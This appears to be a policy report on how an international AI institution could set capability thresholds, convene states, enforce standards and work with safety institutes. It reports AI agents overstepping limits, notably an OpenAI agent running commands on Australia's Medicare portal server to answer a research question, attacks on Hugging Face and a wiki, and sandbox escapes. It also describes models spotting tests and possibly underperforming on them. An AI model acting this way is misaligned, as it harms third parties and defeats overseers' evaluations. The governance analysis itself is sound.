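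The cause of the break in the trend is disputed. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the break is mostly catching up and may not last. I find this plausible, since the data come from one company and only a few of the models are recent. But a sudden catch-up can push a model past a threshold just as quickly as a lasting acceleration can.

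Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A developer held to a limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. Loss would work better as one of several triggers.

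### Thresholds based on test results

A test measures ability more directly than compute or loss does. The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included a threshold for AI research, but the three companies put it in different places:

- Anthropic's was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company.
- OpenAI's "High" level was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" level included a model that made a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
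- Google DeepMind's first "critical capability level" was a model whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with the historical rate.

A model could easily cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Anthropic's. If states relied on the companies' definitions, one developer's model would trigger a meeting while a rival's equally capable model would not.

Any of these sentences would be hard to turn into a test. METR (2026) pointed out in July that most benchmarks for improving AI training have no human score, or only a score for what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems in these benchmarks are often unlike frontier research. Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers ranged from about twofold to fourfold and were based on the researchers' own impressions.

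Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose states agree to meet when a model succeeds in at least half its attempts at a certain cyberattack, and the testers make ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent has a 37 percent chance of triggering a meeting by mistake, and there is a 17 percent chance that the test will miss a model with a true rate of 60 percent. With 100 attempts, both errors fall below 3 percent, but if the task takes a week, that many attempts take a lot of money and time.

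More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In November, a study listed among METR's *Notes* compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that can tell them apart might also learn to hold back only on the tests that matter for a threshold.

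Developers can allow for such errors by acting before they are certain that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. States could likewise agree to meet when a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which would give them earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

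### Thresholds based on incidents

If a model breaks into a company, that proves it can, and no benchmark is needed. But incidents depend on circumstances as well as ability. A mediocre model in a poorly secured sandbox may cause an incident that a much stronger model in a secure one would not.

The developer may also not know about an incident. OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In another case, the company did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that unnamed employees had known about the wiki for weeks. An incident threshold therefore works only if developers look for incidents and have to report them.

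### From a crossing to a meeting

The Call asks for an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Suppose a developer in California finds that its new, unreleased model can break into most hospital networks. These are the steps between that discovery and a decision by governments:

| Step | What the Call specifies | What a working procedure would need |
|---|---|---|
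| Choosing the threshold | Nothing | A figure or test, with a date for revising it |
| Measuring the model | Testing before deployment and independent evaluation, but no link to thresholds | A named tester, and someone to check the result |
| Declaring the crossing | Nothing | One named person or body with a deadline |
| Informing governments | Nothing | A contact point in each country that answers day and night |
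| Calling the meeting | The institution does it | Authority to act without the home state's consent |
| Attending | "States" | A rule on which states attend, and whether the developer does |
| Timing | "When" thresholds are crossed | A limit in hours or days |
| Deciding | Nothing | A list of possible outcomes and a voting rule |

Who declares that a threshold has been crossed matters most. The developer knows first but has a commercial reason to delay the declaration. A safety institute in the developer's home state could check the result, though its government might prefer to keep a valuable new capability secret. The head of the institution could make the final decision after hearing from both. This would protect the decision from either one's interests, but governments would have to trust that person a great deal.

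Deciding which states attend involves a conflict between secrecy and fairness. Telling 193 governments that a particular model can break into hospital computers also tells their spies which weights to steal. If only a handful of rich states attend, the others won't know that their hospitals are at risk. One solution would be to tell all states what the danger is and how to fix the vulnerabilities, but share the details of the model only with a smaller group.

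States should be able to meet quickly, since the UN General Assembly has had a procedure since 1950 for convening an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. The states might then agree on a common assessment, advice to hospitals or a request to the developer. The Call leaves open whether they could impose anything.

### The World Health Organization's emergency procedure

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a much more complete procedure. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. It asks whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. It must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, such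 as smallpox and SARS.

The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, including news stories, and ask the country concerned to confirm them. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours. The director-general then consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency. The country affected can present its case but has no veto. The director-general may recommend measures to all governments, which do not have to follow them.

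The procedure has failed both to produce timely declarations and to make governments act on them. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In January 2020 the committee was divided over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the declaration came a week later, on 30 January. Many governments then did little, and an independent panel appointed at the request of the WHO's members later called February 2020 a lost month.

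A government also has a reason to report late if it expects other countries to respond with travel bans. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. An AI developer would have the same reason to delay if its report led to a ban while a competitor that reported less kept selling.

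The AI institution could copy both the four questions, which let a government judge an event without a precise threshold, and the use of experts. Under the Call, states would meet, but a small scientific committee can meet sooner and has less to lose by admitting that there is an emergency.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if an accident on its territory may send significant radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then provide the likely cause, measurements and weather conditions as they become available. The convention has no committee and no declaration. Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open at all hours.

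Governments wrote the convention because the Soviet Union did not promptly tell other countries about the Chernobyl accident. The explosion happened on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers arriving at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off alarms because they had radioactive dust on their shoes. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

The duty has gaps because the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state where the accident happened judges whether the radiation is significant. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. European scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, though Russia denied it. Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that it owed other countries no notice, because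 the amounts that reached them were too small to harm anyone.

Neighbouring countries could detect the ruthenium, but the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not notice it, so an AI convention would depend even more on honest reporting. Under the nuclear model, the home state would have to warn the affected country, and it could do so only if its own law required developers to report the incident to it.

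### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an experimental model, which it had no plans to release, on research questions. This one asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays the company's account. When the model could not find the answer, it discovered a way to run commands on the website's server, where it read internal files and source code and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

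The delay before Australia's prime minister heard about the Medicare breach had three parts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring during the test |
| OpenAI's record to its email of 10 September | 29 days | A duty to notify |
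| Email to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials | 9 days | A staffed contact point |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company then delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Staff read it after almost 36 hours. They did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

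Anthony Albanese's signature appeared on the Call on 21 September, about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The public heard about the breach later that week, including in a UN speech covered in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). The breach fits the Call's phrase about unauthorised access to real-world systems, but nobody has said whether the drafters knew of it.

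A duty to notify would have applied only to the 29 days in the middle. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the same rule in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. SB 53 allows 15 days, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or deception that raises the risk of a catastrophe, so it probably would not have covered this one. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which had no duty to tell the Australian government.

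Earlier notice would have let Services Australia repair the portal about three weeks sooner. The agency would also have had more time to replace stolen credentials, although OpenAI's email would not have prompted it to do so, because the email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. The company's later statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, so waiting for a complete account had not made the first one accurate. A good rule would therefore require a short first report within a day or two and corrections afterwards, as the nuclear convention does.

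The direct harm was minor, as Albanese said, so notice three weeks earlier would have changed little at Medicare. Noticing the breach in June might have changed more, because OpenAI could have tightened its tests a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company says its present monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. A duty to monitor models during tests would therefore have been more useful than a notification deadline, which is of little use without monitoring.

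Someone must also decide which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI's agents failed to get past access controls at a fourth Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The company judged that this incident did not meet its own criterion for disclosure because the material the agents downloaded seemed to be public. Failed break-ins are useful to know about, for the same reason that airlines report near misses as well as crashes.

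Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying it of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior". The government's own review asked it to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). At the Security Council on 23 September, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for some form of international incident reporting, Xinhua reported. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, went further and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

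None of this requires states to meet. A message to the right office would have been enough for the Medicare breach. It would be better for the institution to handle incident reports separately and convene states only for dangers that many countries share.

### Whether states would meet too late

One objection to convening is that a threshold crossing is discovered only after a model exists, when states can no longer prevent it. The Medicare breach lends this some support because the model responsible was internal, so a meeting timed to its release would have come after the harm. A model that is good at AI research could also help build its successor before states had agreed on an agenda.

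Compute thresholds partly answer the objection because a developer knows its planned compute in advance. In a ten-week training run, if the developer gave notice within the first two weeks, as the EU's rule would require, and states met a week later, at least seven weeks would remain. But the states would be discussing a forecast, with few test results. They could ask the developer to test checkpoints during training and meet again if one came close to a dangerous level.

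A developer can also keep a finished model unreleased for some time. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users. During such a period, governments could have hospitals and power companies repair their software, and ask for stronger protection of the model's weights. A late meeting is still useful if it gives defenders a few weeks' head start.

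The objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. For such models, states would have to meet before publication, so the developer would have to announce its plans and wait.

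## What enforcement would require

The Call gives the institution no power to punish anyone, so if states met and concluded that a developer had broken the agreed standards, governments would have to act on the institution's findings. The developer's home state would be best placed to act, but it may not want to.

### Acting against a company and against a state

A company's home country can fine it, search its offices, and make it a crime to release an untested model. The penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million, while the Californian maximum per violation is less than the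 company takes in during half an hour.

The EU can fine foreign developers that sell in Europe, but other governments without a frontier developer of their own have much weaker laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no public bodies that evaluate models could act on the results. A developer that skipped the institution's tests would therefore not violate any such requirement in 19 of the 20 jurisdictions.

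Enforcement against a state becomes necessary when it can't or won't control its developers, or runs the dangerous project itself. No outside police force can search a government's data centre, so other states can only penalise a government that refuses.

### From published findings to sanctions

| Measure | Who decides | Cost to the target | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | The institution | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost customers | The home state, by withholding evidence |
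| Loss of membership benefits | The institution's members | No vote, and no recognition of its tests abroad | The target's friends among the members |
| Refusal of market access | Each importing government, or the EU | Lost sales in that market | Courts, or a home state that threatens tariffs |
| Limits on chip supply | The few governments whose companies make chips and chipmaking machines | Slower growth, though existing chips keep working | Any major supplier's government, above all the United States |
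| Sanctions by states | Each government, or all 27 EU members together | Frozen assets and no access to foreign banks | A single EU member, for EU sanctions |
| Security Council measures | The Council | Anything up to a complete trade ban or military action | Any of five permanent members |

An institution's published finding can do a lot of damage if governments with more power act on it. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious failings in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. ICAO itself grounded no aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from adding American routes. The rating did not recover until 2025.

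Losing membership benefits would mostly hurt countries that depend on the institution for evaluations. The United States and China can evaluate models themselves, and a state that never joined has no benefits to lose. Members should probably not withhold incident warnings from any country, because an attacker who takes over computers there can use them to attack other countries.

A government that bars a developer from its market also hurts its own businesses, which lose a product they may rely on. It may face retaliation. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

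Restricting chip supply would be a stronger means of enforcement because so few companies control it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) identify the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as bottlenecks alongside TSMC and ASML, and conclude that governments could in the worst case halt the production of new AI chips. But by the count they use, the world already had about 20 million such chips, and an embargo would not disable them. They leave open how governments should respond once they detect a violation. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at states outside the treaty, and would move on to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions if the controls failed.

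The case of the Chinese company Huawei gives some idea of the effect. The United States restricted Huawei's supplies in 2019, and in 2020 extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021. In 2023 it sold a phone with an advanced chip made in China. The restrictions hurt and delayed Huawei, but also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

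The same lever is much harder to use against the United States. The Dutch government could in theory stop ASML from selling machines to American chip factories, but ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, and the US government could block exports of the light sources.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the only UN body that can order all member states to impose sanctions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then require governments to cut trade, transport and communications with a country, and can authorise military force if that is not enough. The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In September 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so it could presumably do the same for an AI system that was attacking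 hospitals.

A Chapter VII resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member can vote on Chapter VII measures even when it is the target, so the United States and China could each block sanctions over the conduct of its own developers, or sanctions against a friendly country.

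The veto does not apply to the Security Council's procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc reported. The Council can keep discussing the subject even if the United States or China opposes the proposed institution. If a veto blocks a resolution, the General Assembly must debate the matter within ten working days, but it can only recommend sanctions.

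A veto can also end fact-finding that depends on the Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and 11 countries later set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. The institution would be less vulnerable to a veto if its right to investigate came from its own founding agreement.

Governments have once made the veto work in favour of enforcement. Under the Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, a party to the nuclear agreement could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. An AI agreement could copy this clause, but the United States and China would have to give up in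 advance the power to protect themselves with a veto.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on governments without relying on a treaty or the Security Council. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. Visiting experts grade a country's laws against these recommendations and judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

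FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains what happens after a bad report. A country with poor grades on 20 or more recommendations, for instance, has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with it and can place it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. To leave the list, the country must complete all or nearly all of the plan and pass an inspection visit. Countries with more serious failings go on the "black list". FATF calls for extra checks on business with every country on the black list, and for countermeasures against the worst.

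The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list on 30 October 2026 and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on its blacklist (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It also warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

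National law requires banks to act on some of these listings. Britain requires banks and other regulated firms to make extra checks on customers in black-listed countries. Until 30 June 2026 the duty also covered grey-listed countries, but HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that it now applies only to the black list. Banks may still choose to avoid a grey-listed country, because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this pressure from banks and investors "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019).

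### How well listing works

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP.

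A country's banking problems might scare investors away even if FATF published nothing. To isolate the effect of the listing, Lagarda and Verastegui compared inflows just before and just after the publication date, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

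Several earlier studies that Lagarda and Verastegui review found little or no effect. Kudrle found almost none in 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. Using monthly records of bank payments, Collin and colleagues found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Banks also judge risk using many competing lists, and specialist companies sell them profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a warning about a whole country.

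Governments may reform because they believe a listing will hurt, even if it does little damage. That would be enough for FATF if the reforms were real, but a country can pass the right laws and then fail to enforce them. Lagarda and Verastegui measured money flows and did not test whether listing reduces money laundering.

Powerful countries are less likely to be listed. FATF's members decide by consensus, so a country with enough allies can usually avoid a listing. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it has never listed the country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. By contrast, the smaller members Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, which all signed the Call, have each spent time on the grey list.

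The institution could publish a similar list of countries that fail to supervise their AI developers. It would first need businesses with a reason to act on the list, as banks have because they risk a fine if they ignore a warning about a customer. A company that buys an untested model usually risks nothing until the model causes harm. Courts could change this by making such buyers liable for the damage, and insurers could charge them higher premiums.

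### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each national regulator to deal with its own companies. Trade penalties would be tied to certification. A certified country would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check that the country had the necessary laws and enforced them.

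Members would then refuse imports from countries without a certificate. The ban would cover both AI services and goods that had such AI in their supply chain. Members could also stop exporting chips to those countries. A country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before receiving a certificate.

That last condition deals with a common weakness of sanctions. Each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, so nobody acts. Under Trager and colleagues' rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments that wanted to spare the violator would need a joint decision to change them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had a related rule that restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Every UN member state eventually joined, although the protocol also gave poorer countries money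 to comply.

Trade restrictions are harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical but can't tell whether its designers used a particular model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. Restricting chips and paid AI services would be practical sooner than banning every product made with AI's help.

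They also warn that if a key state left, others might follow and the strict version of the agreement could collapse. More immediately, such a state may never join. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse American AI services, including many of the best models, and few governments would do that to their own economies. If it joined, almost any other country would want a certificate, because Washington has so much influence over the supply of chips. The design could work well against small countries that harboured a reckless developer, but it could do little to discipline the countries where the leading developers are.

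### A release without the agreed tests

Suppose a company in a non-member country releases a model without running the agreed tests, and the model can break into hospital networks. The company's government sees no reason to intervene.

If the company offers the model as a hosted service, the weights stay on its servers and customers use the model over the internet. Member governments could cut off the company's access to any servers it rents on their territory. Where it rents no servers, they could order app stores and internet providers to block the service, forbid local companies to buy it, and stop banks from processing the payments. They could lift these measures once the company had let independent evaluators run the missing tests.

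Italy tried a version of this in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. Some Italians had still reached ChatGPT through servers abroad, but the lost business was enough to make OpenAI negotiate.

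In the hypothetical case, blocking the service in member countries would not stop criminals elsewhere from using it to attack hospitals in those countries. But the company could still see the criminals' requests, close their accounts, and fix or withdraw the model for everyone. As long as it has that control, pressure on the company can reduce the danger.

If a company publishes a model's weights, it loses control over who uses the model within hours, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without the company's knowledge. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the weights of its R1 model remained available, and American cloud companies were soon offering the model from their own servers.

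Safety training built into the weights gives little protection. In 2023 Palisade Research removed most of it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Users can rent the expensive hardware that a large model needs. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a criminal group could rent for well under $100 an hour at 2025 prices.

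Governments could still ask the main download sites to remove the model's files, which would slow casual users. They could also require cloud companies to refuse to run the model and to check who rents large numbers of chips. These rules would not affect people who have their own hardware or who run smaller versions of the model on a home computer. Hospitals' only defense against those users would be to repair their software.

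Published weights make testing easier for the institution, because every safety institute could download the model and run the missing tests without the company's permission. But the results would come too late to prevent the release. Members could fine the company if it had assets on their territory, or cut off its supply of chips for its next model. These penalties could influence the release only if they were announced beforehand and the company believed members would impose them.

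### Is an institution without enforcement useless?

An institution without enforcement powers might detect violations but fail to stop them. The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration in the 1990s, and North Korea still built a bomb. A developer that expects to earn billions from a new model may be willing to accept a critical report. A government that considers AI vital to its security will be even harder to embarrass.

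Supporters can cite two precedents for changing behaviour through shared facts and reputational damage, both of which relied on someone with real power using the findings. Thailand's airlines lost routes after an audit by a body that could not ground them, because foreign regulators controlled the routes. Grey-listed countries carry out long action plans for an organisation that can't fine them, because banks control the money. The institution's reports would need readers with similar power, such as the EU's AI Office, large customers or insurers.

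AI companies have sometimes restrained themselves without being ordered to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of 2026. They may have acted out of genuine concern or to avoid stricter laws. These cases are weak evidence that reputation is enough to restrain companies, because the prospect of enforcement may also have influenced them.

Shared facts help most when companies would behave better if they were sure their rivals would too. Bengio told the Security Council that the race resulted from the companies' own choices: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." A company may still fear that a competitor will skip the tests and overtake it. If the institution could confirm that both had run the tests, each would have less reason to cheat, and nobody would have to punish either. Such confirmation would not help with a developer that wants to win whatever the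 others do.

Giving the institution power to punish could also make companies less open with it. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a system for pilots to report near misses, but pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over running the system the following year. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and has received more than two million reports. Pilots who report promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake, but not for a crime or an accident. AI developers might likewise report more failures to an institution that could not fine them, while national regulators kept the power to punish deliberate violations.

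## How the institution would relate to safety institutes and existing UN bodies

Most national safety institutes already study failures and advise governments but can't punish anyone, much like NASA in the pilots' reporting system. The institution would need them from the start, because few other public bodies have staff who can test frontier models or permission from developers to do so.

### What the safety institutes can do

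The UK AI Security Institute is the best equipped of the safety institutes. It opened in November 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release. It can't require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on agreements with them. Companies that cooperate get free work from specialists and stay on good terms with a government that could regulate them. But a company could refuse, or hand over a model only a few days before launch.

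| Body | Where it sits | Resources | Legal right to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A government department | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its tasks | Yes, under the AI Act |
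| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for its parent centre, founded in 2022 | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million at its founding | None |

The American center signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST an advisory role. It is therefore unclear whether the new access will help the center's own tests, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues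 (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution paper.

In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish the framework. Foreign institutes therefore can't tell whether their tests repeat the American ones.

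The US government can also hold back a model without a licensing law. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants mentioned the government's hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Afterwards, many countries in an American-led supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with legal powers over developers. If a company's documents leave doubts about a model, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model through its interface or source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Office also buys in expertise, and in 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing dangerous capabilities. If the Office adopted one of the institution's tests, developers selling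 in Europe would have to take that test seriously, whatever their own governments thought of it.

### The International Network and its joint tests

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on measurement. The change also removed the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year.

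Members have tested models together three times. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a "proof-of-concept". They wanted to find out whether different governments could run the same test and get comparable results. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text.

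Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safety training still works outside English. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. Another language model graded the answers, and human speakers checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The automatic grader's reliability also varied, so the teams still needed people who spoke each language.

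The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The EU AI Office was one of only three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The organisers cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. This was sensible for a new method, but it gave governments little they could use to judge a particular model.

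The Network seems to have stopped running exercises after its third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later one published. In the sixteen months between the third exercise and that study, agents broke out of several developers' sandboxes and attacked outside organisations.

The first two exercises also used models that anyone could download, so they did not show whether a company would let ten governments examine an unreleased model. Companies had given two governments such access in late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

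In July 2026 the members of the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and finished their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer grades, such as multiple-choice questions. Its most useful advice is that evaluators comparing models should always grade answers in the same way but need not always give every model the same prompt. If they want to know the most a model can do, they should look for the best prompt for each model and record every change, because a prompt that suits one model and confuses another will give a false ranking.

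The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, deliberate attempts to defeat a model's restrictions, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed it exactly could still have missed everything that went wrong in the summer of 2026. The members know this, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

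### Which testers signed the Call

Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, four of the Network's nine member countries, signed the Call at its launch, as did the European Commission, which runs the AI Office. France joined within days. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not sign at launch, so the Call began without the two institutes with the most experience testing unreleased models. It also had no link to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and research institutes formed in February 2025. That association is outside the Network too.

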